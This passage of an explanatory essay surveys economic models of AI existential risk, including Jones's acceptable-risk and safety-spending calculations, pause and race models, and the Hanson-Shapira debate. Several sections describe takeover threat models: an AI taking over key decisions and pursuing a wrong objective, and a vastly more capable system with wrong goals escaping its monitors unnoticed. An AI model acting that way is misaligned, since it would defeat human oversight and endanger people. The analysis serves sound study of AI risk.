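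Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed Jones's work at a 2025 meeting of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. To estimate gamma, he looked at studies of how the value people place on their lives varies with income. These suggest that a 10% rise in income raises the value of a life by 5% to 10%. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025), he calculated that this implies a gamma of roughly 0.3 to 0.8 in Jones's framework.

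These values lead to a more extreme answer than log utility does. If γ = 0.5, people who grow richer value their lives more in dollars but less as a multiple of their consumption. That multiple starts at six and falls towards two. Because it never reaches ten, the people in Jones's example never stop using AI, although this makes extinction practically certain in the end.

Jones finds such results unappealing. He points out that if gamma is 1 or less, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, and that a large literature in economics uses values above 1. This is a sensible reason to distrust low values of gamma. But he is then partly choosing gamma because he dislikes what low values imply, so the model cannot be independent evidence that caution is right. The studies that Lashkari cites do not establish the right value either, because they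 compare people at existing levels of income, and nobody has observed how people value their lives when everyone is 55 times richer than Americans are now.

### Why longer lives raise the acceptable risk

Jones's second model allows AI to save lives as well as raise consumption. It also spreads growth over time and makes adopting AI a single yes-or-no decision. On the day of adoption, AI kills everyone with probability δ, which is now a one-time risk instead of a hazard rate. If people survive, consumption grows at 10% a year forever, compared with 2% without AI.

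Let U be the discounted sum of the utility of everyone alive, now and in the future. Adopting AI is worthwhile if (1 − δ) · U(with AI) is greater than U(without AI). The largest acceptable risk is therefore

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

Jones assumes that 1% of people die each year without AI, which makes life expectancy 100 years. In the more optimistic version, AI cuts this to 0.5%, so that people live to 200 on average. He also considers a singularity, by which he means that consumption immediately becomes infinite. The largest one-time chance of extinction that Jones finds acceptable in each case is:

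| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Singularity | Singularity, deaths halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For γ = 2, people would accept only slightly more risk for infinite consumption than for 10% growth, because both bring them close to the ceiling on utility. The limit on that risk falls from one in seven to one in fourteen, or 7.1%, because ordinary 2% growth would have brought them part of the way to the ceiling anyway.

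Halving the death rate makes a far bigger difference. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year, after allowing for births, and each person has a 1% chance of dying in a given year, so future utility loses weight at 2% a year. If AI halves the death rate, future utility loses weight at only 1.5% a year, and a constant stream of it becomes worth a third more. Losing a quarter of that larger amount would leave people where they started, so they would accept up to a 25% chance of extinction for the longer lives alone, even if extra income no longer benefited them.

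Jones writes that lower mortality and existential risk come "in the same units", because a person might die of cancer or because of AI, and only the total chance of death matters. A second century of life would also lose its appeal more slowly than extra consumption, such as a fourth television.

This depends on treating human extinction as the sum of eight billion individual deaths. Jones's planner is indifferent between 10% of people certainly dying and a 10% chance that everyone dies. Jones acknowledges that many people feel extinction is worse than that sum, and that this would lower the acceptable risk.

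Jones also assumes that nobody can get the medicine without the dangerous AI. Without it, 1% of people in the model die each year for ever. If ordinary research, or a narrow AI built only for medicine, could eventually produce the same cures, much of the dangerous AI's benefit would disappear, and the acceptable risk would fall back towards the much lower figures for consumption alone. Jones raises narrow medical AI as a possible strategy in his 2025 slides, but the model does not include it.

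Jones finds that caring more about future generations justifies more caution only if AI does not reduce mortality. When he lowers the discount rate, the acceptable extinction risk for a singularity falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ = 2, and it approaches zero as the discount rate does. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. In that example, the weight on future utility falls by 0.55% a year without AI and by only 0.05% with it, so the future with AI is worth eleven times as much.

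A 91% chance of extinction is a strange risk for anyone worried about future generations to accept in exchange for better medicine. The figure is so high partly because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. He also tries a simpler case with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the number of people alive at any time, and the acceptable risk is 50%. That is still far above what any of the sceptical economists of 2023 thought they were asking people to accept.

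### Ordinary growth and the option to pause

The forty-year example assumes that there is no growth without AI and that people cannot wait for AI to become safer. Tom Houlden (2024) changed both assumptions in *"The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk": An Extension for EAs*. He was writing for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and many of whom give great weight to the distant future. He accounts for future generations through the discount rate, with a lower rate giving their welfare more weight.

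Houlden first let the economy grow at 2% a year whenever AI is off, and spread the risk over time. With a gamma of 1.01, Jones's original assumptions give 37 years of AI use, and making ordinary growth available cuts this to 15. In some other cases, Houlden's planner no longer uses AI at all. The change matters much less if AI raises growth to 30% a year, because 2% is then a poor substitute.

Houlden then considered a six-month pause that lowers the hazard rate from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, with AI growth at 30%. The pause makes AI safer to use later but delays the growth. In his cases, the pause was worthwhile only if gamma was low and either the discount rate was also low or the pause achieved the larger reduction in risk. At best, it raised the discounted value of the future by 3.27%. It did slight harm when people were more risk-averse, because they gain less from AI growth and soon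 stop using AI anyway.

Houlden also let the planner choose how long to pause, with the hazard rate falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. At 10% a year, a five-year pause lowers the rate from 1% to about 0.6%, and a thirteen-year pause to 0.27%. He originally concluded that the planner would pause only if risk fell fast and either gamma or the discount rate was low.

On 14 August 2025, Houlden added a correction to the top of the post. His code had found local optima instead of global ones. A program with this fault can settle on an option that is better than similar ones, such as not pausing at all, and miss a very different option that is better still. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that are missing from the original table. Houlden linked to the new code but left the old table in place, so anyone who reads only the table will get too negative a view of pausing.

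The corrected results still depend on how fast a pause would reduce risk, and Houlden chose those rates himself. He warns that a pause would do little unless people used the time for safety research. But his extension shows that the lack of alternatives accounts for much of the size of Jones's gamble. People who can have some growth without AI, or a safer AI later, have less reason to take a one-in-three chance of extinction now.

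### How much to spend on making AI safer

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) then dropped the assumption that people can only accept the risk or reject it. He assumed that somebody will develop AI regardless, and asked how much it would be worth spending to make it less dangerous. He says the question at first seemed too open-ended for standard economics. The risk he considers could come from someone using AI to design a virus deadlier than smallpox, or from a superintelligent AI that people cannot control.

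Jones starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States gave up roughly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) as people stayed at home and businesses closed. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Jones argues that if the risk is anywhere near that large, a comparable effort to reduce it could be worthwhile. He does not claim that 4% was the right amount to give up. In earlier work with two colleagues, he calculated that Americans would have been willing to give up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic's deaths altogether.

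A calculation based on the value of a life gives a similar result. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than annual American GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, the $100,000 comes to more than 5% of GDP per person each year. The calculation gives no weight to future generations or to people in other countries, so a purely selfish American could accept it.

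But $100,000 is what it would be worth paying to remove the risk completely. Money may not be able to do that. In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety, and the best share s to spend on safety satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here δ is the one-time chance of extinction, V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η, the effectiveness of spending, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 1% for δ, 180 for V and 0.01 for η as cautious values. Multiplying them shows that people should spend 1.8% of GDP on safety.

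For the full calculation, Jones assumes that the danger comes in ten years and that spending can remove at most half of the risk. He also assumes that each full year of GDP spent removes half of the removable risk that remains, so spending one year's GDP would lower the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.75%. Despite this poor return, he finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or nearly $5 trillion a year in today's American economy. This would lower the chance of extinction to 0.67%.

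He then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
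| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Every figure here is above 5%, which makes the conclusion look more robust than it is. If the risk is only a fifth of the baseline, or spending is only a fifth as effective, the best amount to spend is zero, because even the first dollar would buy too little safety to be worth spending.

To allow for his uncertainty, Jones ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The extinction risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million, and spending could be useless or highly effective. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When he raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the share of simulations with no spending fell to 13%.

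The average of 8.1% is not itself a recommendation, because a government does not know which simulation resembles the real world. It has to choose one amount for all of them, rather than spend 20% of GDP in the dangerous cases and nothing in the safe ones. Almost none of the simulations start from a risk as low as one in a million, so someone who thinks the risk is that low has no reason to be persuaded by them.

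In public, Jones usually asks for less spending than his averages suggest. In his August 2025 slides, he called it straightforward to justify $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP. A January 2026 interview with Stanford's business school gave a figure of at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026). Jones admitted that he could not give the right number, but said that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He argues that even a 1% chance of catastrophe would justify a large effort, and does not think catastrophe is nearly inevitable. The economist Justin Wolfers has since made a similar cost-benefit case to a wider audience. In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, he said that Americans should get more comfortable with losing their economic bet on AI (Wolfers 2026).

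The two papers are compatible, even though one can justify gambling with extinction and the other supports enormous spending to avoid it. With γ = 2, which Jones also uses in the spending paper, a 1% chance of extinction is well below the 4.9% he finds acceptable in return for 10% growth. It would therefore be rational to go ahead with AI and also spend heavily on making it safer, much as people drive cars and pay for airbags. At a 5% risk, the median researcher's answer to some of the survey questions, the gain in consumption alone would no longer justify going ahead.

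### What the money would buy

Other economists mostly accepted Jones's arithmetic but doubted that it applied to AI. Lashkari pointed out that in the pandemic it was clear who was dying and what it cost to prevent deaths, while it is much less clear what an investment in AI safety would be. Many of the usual proposals would also slow AI development, so a society may not be able to set its safety budget separately from how fast it builds AI. Lashkari estimated that all American investment in AI was then about 1% of GDP, the same amount as Jones's minimum for safety.

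Lashkari also questioned the survey of AI researchers. People are bad at estimating very small probabilities, and critics have complained that the survey's questions start from the viewpoint of those who fear extinction. This affects Jones's results somewhat less because his baseline risk of 1% is only a fifth of the lower median. But if the researchers overestimated the risk by a factor of 25 or more, his other baseline assumptions no longer justify spending anything.

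Joshua Gans, an economist who attended the NBER conference where Jones presented the spending paper, thought that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligence was to slow AI down dramatically. In *i think we will be ok*, he predicted that this would not happen, because AI is too valuable. He took some comfort from this, arguing that if people value a superintelligence too much to threaten it, it has no reason to kill them in self-defence. This argument addresses only self-defence, but the basic case for catastrophe also includes a system that seeks control to achieve some other goal.

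The economist Judith Chevalier looked for evidence of what people pay to avoid extinction. Her comment *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025) appears with Jones's paper in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. She called his main conclusion incontrovertible if one accepts the experts' forecasts, but noted that his evidence on the value of life comes from dangers that kill people one at a time. Asteroids are a better comparison, because a large one could kill everyone.

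By Chevalier's rough estimate, the United States has spent at most $3 billion on finding and deflecting asteroids. This lowered the chance of one wiping out the American population over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. In a population of 340 million, that is equivalent to saving about 4,000 lives at roughly $750,000 each. The equivalent figure in Jones's paper is $7.5 million, because the danger arrives in ten years, when someone who is 40 now would have only 30 years left to lose. Judging by asteroid spending, Americans pay about a tenth as much to avoid extinction as Jones assumes they should.

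This could mean that people really care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths. Chevalier also offers a simpler explanation, that the public finds it hard to think about tiny probabilities. In a 2023 survey, 60% of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA and only 9% thought NASA should not work on it at all, so the low budget does not look like a considered choice. If the budget is a mistake, we can learn little from it about the right amount to spend on asteroids or AI. It is better evidence of what governments are likely to do. Chevalier remarked that Congress and the president kept up spending on asteroids in the 2026 budget while cutting spending on AI risk.

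She also raised a problem that Jones's model cannot represent, because it has only one decision-maker. A country that pays for Covid vaccines can give them to its own citizens first, but preventing extinction protects even the countries that pay nothing, so each has a reason to let others pay. The problem could be worse with AI, because if the United States restrains its own companies, a poorer country with more to gain from growth might take bigger risks and undo the benefit.

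Jones sees the same difficulty among the companies. In the interview with Gilson, he described their race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Each laboratory reasons that slowing down would not stop AI from arriving, and that it might be more careful than its rivals, so it may as well stay in the race. Jones has suggested taxing the specialised chips that run AI and spending the money on safety research. He also mentioned international controls like those on nuclear weapons, but doubted that they would be enough if billions of people had access to the equivalent of a launch button.

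In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argued that bottlenecks will delay the economic benefits of AI but may make the dangers arrive sooner. An AI that is superhuman only at programming cannot transform the whole economy, but it could help someone break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. In terms of his 2023 rule, g may stay low for years while δ is already high. Continuing would then be hardest to justify in the early years of powerful AI, even if its eventual benefits are enormous.

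Jones now works for Anthropic, one of the companies racing to develop AI. According to the author's note in a Chinese translation of the essay, he has been a paid employee, on leave from Stanford, since 30 June 2026, and Anthropic first contacted him about joining after he had finished writing the essay. The job cannot have influenced either of his papers on existential risk, but it gives him a financial interest in what he says from now on about how fast AI should be developed.

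## Other economic models of AI risk, and what they leave out

Jones's stopping rule covers how far to take AI. Speed doesn't affect the risk in this model, because each step up in wealth carries a fixed danger however quickly people take it. Other economists have built models in which speed does matter, and they disagree about whether going faster or slower is safer.

### Waiting to see whether AI is harmful

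*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes the best-known case for going slowly. In their model, each industry can keep its old technology or switch to AI, which improves faster. AI may turn out to be harmful. If it does, the harm appears at a random time, every industry then using AI suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. Their example of an irreversible use is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

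Waiting pays because each quiet year is evidence of safety. Let μ be the probability that AI is harmful, and λ the chance per year that the harm appears if it is. As long as nothing happens, μ changes at the rate

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20%. They took a median estimate of existential risk of about 10% from a survey of AI experts and doubled it to allow for lesser disasters. With λ at 5%, μ falls to 8.4% after twenty years without a disaster and to 3.3% after forty.

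If AI suits every industry equally well, an industry should switch once

Qₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (d − 1)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)].

Qₙ and Qₒ are the industry's yearly output with the new technology (AI) and the old one, and these outputs grow at rates gₙ and gₒ. η is the probability that the industry cannot switch back, d is the yearly damage from AI as a multiple of its output, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is what the industry gains this year by using AI. The right side is the probability of getting stuck with AI this year multiplied by the resulting loss, which is the old technology's output from then on plus the amount by which AI's damage exceeds its output.

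Acemoglu and Lensman let damage range from one to five times output and assume that half of industries cannot switch back after adopting AI. On the best path, full adoption then takes about 40 years if AI raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. The better technology spreads more slowly because, in this model, the damage grows with AI's abilities and never ends. At a discount rate of 4%, a loss that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year costs $71 in today's money, while one that grows by 3.8% costs $500. Much of the extra delay therefore comes from choosing a growth rate just below the discount rate. The effect reverses in industries where AI does less damage than it produces.

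Without regulation, companies switch to AI too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes on AI use that vary by industry, or a ban in the most dangerous industries until AI has a longer record of safe use.

This advice depends on the model's assumption that people learn just as much about AI's harms when hardly anybody uses it. Gans (2024) examined the same calls for a pause and concluded that if regulators learn from AI in actual use, faster adoption is generally better, especially where they can reverse it. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early trials in a few industries might be worthwhile as a way to learn about harms.

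Their argument also fits extinction poorly, since nobody would be left to switch back. In their model, AI improves at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts it, so slow adoption would not reduce the risk from a misaligned system inside a laboratory. Cowen's argument about bottlenecks had the same weakness.

### Growing through the danger

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, both of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argue that faster technological progress usually makes long-term survival more likely. They start with dangers that come from having a technology, rather than from inventing it. A world with nuclear weapons, for example, runs some risk every year that it has them. If humanity is going to pass through every level of technology in turn, moving faster means spending fewer years at each dangerous level. If progress stops at a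 dangerous level, even a small yearly risk eventually leads to catastrophe. If later technology never becomes safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed, though faster progress may bring it sooner.

They expect later technology to be safer because people will be richer. Let A be the most that people could consume at a given level of technology, and x the share of it that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, partly by doing without risky products. The hazard rate is

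k · Aᵃ · xᵇ, with b > a > 0 and b > 1,

where k is a constant. If x stays the same, better technology is more dangerous. But because b is larger than a, a richer society can become safer without consuming less. Suppose that a = 1, b = 2 and technology doubles. Halving x then keeps consumption where it was and cuts the hazard rate in half.

A poor society in this model gives up no consumption for safety, so the hazard rate rises as technology improves. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, and eventually they spend enough on safety for the hazard rate to fall. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. Humanity has a chance of avoiding catastrophe forever only if gamma is greater than 1. Otherwise, extra consumption stays too attractive for the hazard rate to fall fast enough.

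Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example sets gamma at 1.5 and the current hazard rate at about 0.1% a year. They took the hazard rate from a 2007 review of climate economics, not from work on AI. It starts to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead would add 0.7 percentage points to that chance, because humanity would skip ten years of risk. The gain is small partly because the danger lasts for centuries. Their formula implies that the hazard rate eventually declines by only 0.4% a year.

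They assume all technology speeds up together, including vaccines, monitoring and other protections. If safety instead improves at its own pace, the result can reverse. In one of their examples, humanity has some chance of survival if technology grows slowly, but faster growth makes catastrophe certain because safety cannot keep up. People who want to slow AI are mostly worried about something like this, where one technology advances faster than its safeguards.

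Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that the government chooses the right amount of safety, and they acknowledge that a severe enough policy failure would overturn their conclusion. Chevalier found that spending on asteroid defence is low, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

If the danger comes from inventing technologies, moving faster could raise or lower the risk, depending partly on whether running two risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after the other. In the newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". A passage quoted in 2PM's blog post *Strategy* (2026) adds that there is a maximum safe speed if danger rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments. Cowen shared the abstract in a Marginal Revolution post,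 also titled *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), and called the paper "self-recommending".

### Growth after an AI takeover

Neither of these models contains an AI that acts on its own. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, include one. Jakub Growiec of the Warsaw School of Economics and Klaus Prettner of the Vienna University of Economics and Business consider transformative AI, by which they mean machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of catastrophe, and they calculate it as

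p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the probability that such AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over the most important decisions, and p₃ that it is then misaligned. p₄ is the probability that an AI that starts with good aims cannot correct them when circumstances change. If all four are 50%, p(doom) is 19%. Growiec and Prettner call this case "radically agnostic", which is nearly Cowen's phrase from 2023. They chose their sample inputs to match the public estimates of well-known people and decline to make a prediction of their own.

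Like Cowen, they think slow human decisions would hold the economy back. But they expect competition to push companies to take people out of those decisions, since companies that keep people involved will lose to those that don't. So in their model, explosive growth of 20% to 30% a year requires an AI takeover. Without one, they assume growth of 1.75%.

People's fate afterwards depends on what the AI maximises. If it maximises only a good that people don't need, such as the paperclips in a well-known thought experiment, it uses no resources to keep people alive. If it maximises some of the things people need but not others, it may stop providing the others, such as fresh water or oxygen.

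A slower failure is also possible if growth has side effects that become more dangerous as the economy expands, and an AI whose aims people fixed too early ignores them. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, rich people spend money on safety in this situation, but here nobody does. In the simplest version, humanity's expected survival time after the takeover is √(π/(2εg)), where g is the growth rate and ε measures how strongly growth adds to the danger. Doubling the growth rate shortens that time by about 30%.

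Growiec and Prettner then ask what chance of immediate extinction would be worth accepting for 30% growth instead of 1.75%. With a discount rate of 3%, the answer is 45% if gamma is 1, 0.28% if gamma is 1.5, and about 0.001% if gamma is 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table and formula give 0.28%.)

For gamma above 1, Growiec and Prettner find that almost no risk is acceptable. Their limits are far stricter than Jones's largely because their model implies a very high value of life, and their assumptions about AI don't explain the difference. Their utility function gives life no value at a consumption level of 1, and the numbers in their tables fit only if people today consume about 47,000 times that much. With gamma at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones used six. Putting his figure into their calculation raises the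 acceptable risk at that gamma from 0.28% to about 16%. Their call for more safety research doesn't depend on such a high value, because Jones also supports heavy spending with his much lower one.

### The same journey at three speeds

Most of the disagreement about how fast to develop AI is about what causes the danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses two terms that go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard is the danger of having an AI of a given capability in the world, and it builds up over time. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger AI whose properties nobody yet knows, and it builds up with each advance, however long the advance takes. Gan also assumes that safety research makes later systems less dangerous.

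Suppose that AI must pass through ten more levels of capability before it becomes safe, and that people can choose to cover them in 5, 10 or 20 years. With invented hazard rates, the total chance of catastrophe is:

| What causes the danger | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% for each year on the way | 4.9% | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| 1% for each new level | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
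| 1% for each new level, halved by every five years of safety research | 6.7% | 4.9% | 2.9% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic case is like the first row, where hurrying is best. Jones's model is like the second, where speed makes no difference. People who want to slow AI down usually have something like the third in mind. All of these dangers could exist at once, and then the best speed depends on how large each is.

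In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, slower adoption reduces how much of the economy is exposed to a disaster but does not change the chance of one, so the model does not fit in the table. Suppose that AI turns out to be harmful, that the harm appears at their rate of 5% a year, and that half of industries cannot switch back. If AI spreads evenly through the economy over five years, an average of 44% of the economy ends up stuck with it, compared with 32% if it spreads over twenty years.

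### When companies choose the speed

So far a single planner has chosen the speed for everyone. Several papers from 2026 instead ask what competing companies would choose.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two companies that can develop AI at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a slower, fixed rate. Neither company faces danger as long as the more advanced one stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, both face a hazard rate that can rise with the gap. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

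Suppose profits grow by 4% a year if both companies race and by 2% if both keep to the pace of safety research. If the hazard rate from racing is constant, the companies do better at the safe pace only when that rate is above 2% a year. They would accept one percentage point of risk for one point of growth, whereas Jones's rule requires at least six points. The thresholds differ because the companies count only their lost profits, while Jones counts people's lives.

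Fudenberg and Koh find that the companies race when the risk is low. When it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and they can restrain themselves without a law. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Restraint is harder if companies can hide their progress, because one can build a large lead before its rival notices.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more companies join, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a certain number, they all race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In the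 model, restricting computing power can lower the risk when there are many companies but raise it when there are few, because they would have used some of that computing power for safety.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies. The takeoff, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, takes 18 months if the companies race. It takes 69 months if a common rule limits the share of computing power they use to make AI more capable, with the limit set to maximise the companies' own combined payoff. The chance of catastrophe during takeoff is 75% in the race and 4.1% under the rule.

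Gan finds that one company slowing down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. Requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, while leaving it free to race, lowers the risk only to 53.6%. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so by Gan's reasoning it will not slow the race.

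### Where the probability comes from

Gan derived the risk of catastrophe only partly from the behaviour of companies. The 75%, the 18 months and the number of companies all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then adjusted how strongly the contest rewards speed until the model's companies raced at the pace in that example.

The 4.1% is a result of the model, but it depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Gan inferred this from another of the group's judgements, that a system of outside safety assessments would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. This implies that a year of safety research at the usual rate removes almost two-thirds of the danger from every later system. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured this effect. That paper considers a regulator who promises to keep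 the danger below a monthly limit and to delay AI by no more than a year. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan inferred, no policy would let the regulator keep both promises.

The other race models have a similar gap. Fudenberg and Koh assume how the hazard rate depends on the distance between AI and safety research. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes how quickly the chance of a safe AGI rises from zero towards certainty as research continues. These economists can work out how incentives change what companies do, but they have to assume how dangerous those actions are.

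The earlier models assume even more. Jones, Acemoglu and Lensman, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner all choose a level of risk at the start. Growiec and Prettner leave p(doom) open and calculate how high it could be and still be tolerable. A government could use such models to decide what to do if the risk is 1% or 10%. It couldn't use them to estimate the risk, so people could accept every equation and still disagree about how large the risk is.

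None of these papers derives the probability of catastrophe from the behaviour of AI systems. In the race models, AI is a product that comes with a chance of disaster. Growiec and Prettner come closer to doing so, because in their model, once an AI with the wrong objective has taken over, people die as a result of its ordinary optimisation. The exchange-economy model on LessWrong works similarly. But Growiec and Prettner can only guess at p₃, the probability that the AI has the wrong objective, which is close to what Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about in 2023.

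Cowen asked that year for a model that people could inspect and test against data. Anyone can inspect the new papers' assumptions, and the race models improve on the software version of Carlsmith's report because their risk depends on what companies do. But nobody can yet test the papers' risk estimates. An epidemic modeler, by contrast, can estimate from case counts how many people each patient infects, then compare the forecast with the next month's cases.

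An equivalent model of AI would need measurements of how often systems pursue unintended aims, how this changes as they become more capable, and how often people catch and correct it. Researchers can at least test for these. The model would also need an estimate of what an uncorrected system could do to the world, and there are no past catastrophes to base one on.

The race models do make some predictions that people could check much sooner, for example that companies will put a smaller share of their resources into safety as they face more rivals. Confirming this would be good evidence about how companies behave, but not about whether the chance of catastrophe is 75% or 0.75%.

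## Robin Hanson: why he still expects gradual change

The race models assume a level of danger and predict how companies would respond to it. Hanson argues that the danger itself is small. He has argued this since at least 2008, when he debated Yudkowsky, then his co-blogger on Overcoming Bias, about whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind.

Hanson holds a form of gradualism, the view that AI will advance and spread in many small steps, leaving time to notice and correct faults. Gradual change can still be fast, but he expects many organisations and AIs to advance together.

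He gave his reasons in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019 with a group that researches the future of AI, and again in his 2023 essay for Quillette. On his account, a sudden takeover ("foom") requires all of the following:

1. A very large advance in AI comes all at once.
2. The same advance improves AI at a wide range of tasks, and one project keeps it to itself.
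3. The AI becomes an agent, which acts on goals of its own, instead of a tool.
4. Its goals change radically as it grows.
5. Its owners, who test and monitor it, fail to notice.

If an AI misbehaves without all this, Hanson sees an ordinary principal-agent problem.

In July 2024 he defended this view for two hours against Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates. Hanson put the chance of catastrophe below 1% and Shapira put it around 50%, according to Shapira's announcement, *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*. This time Hanson divided the sudden takeover scenario into seven assumptions. In his commentary on the debate, *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* (2024), Shapira illustrates the reasoning by giving each assumption a 50% chance, which makes the chance of all seven 0.8% if they are independent.

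Shapira objected that anyone can make a claim look unlikely by splitting it into enough conditions, and that he could just as easily list everything that has to go right for humanity to be safe. Hanson answered that the conditions could be correlated, but that Shapira would then have to say what single event would cause them all. Shapira proposed a rapid increase in intelligence. He argued that a system that had become enormously more capable and had the wrong goals would probably have escaped its monitors as well.

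If the rapid increase has a 50% chance, and each of the other six assumptions has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all seven is 13%. These numbers are invented, but they show why most of the argument between Hanson and his critics is about whether a single large jump in ability is plausible.

### Large jumps in ability

Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when it comes in a few big pieces. In the 2019 interview he explained why lumpiness matters, using an average wait of two centuries for human-level AI. If AI needs only one breakthrough, equally likely in any year, there is a half-percent chance that it comes next year. Hanson agreed that this would be high enough to justify working on the problem at once. The chance that it comes within fifty years is 22%. But if AI needs four equally hard breakthroughs, one after the other, with the same total average wait, the chance within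 fifty years is only 1.9%.

He then argued that most progress isn't very lumpy. The few most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations, and this pattern is the same in every academic field. The best locomotives have improved fairly smoothly in speed and efficiency since about 1800. Big ideas also need many small ones to make them work. He accepted that AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, was a lump, but no larger than others in the previous seventy years of computing.

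However, much of the reassurance in this example comes from the two centuries. Smooth progress gives people more warning, but for the same average wait, it also makes a long delay less likely. Suppose the average wait is ten years. If AI needs only one breakthrough, there is a 14% chance that it takes more than twenty years to arrive. If it needs ten equal steps, that chance falls to 0.5%.

Hanson thought in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. In 2024 he still thought it could take a hundred years, and said it was "not at all crazy" that people would still do some jobs better than AI in 2100. The companies that build AI already use it for much of their own programming and research, so his longer estimates look much weaker now than in 2019, though a few jobs could last until 2100.

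Shapira's main evidence for large jumps is human evolution. Natural selection enlarged the human brain until a baby's head could barely fit through its mother's pelvis, which suggests that each increase still helped. Engineers building AI don't face that limit. Hanson replied that people had large brains for half a million years before much happened. He said humans were set apart by culture, by which he means the ability to work out which of other people's habits are worth copying and then copy them.

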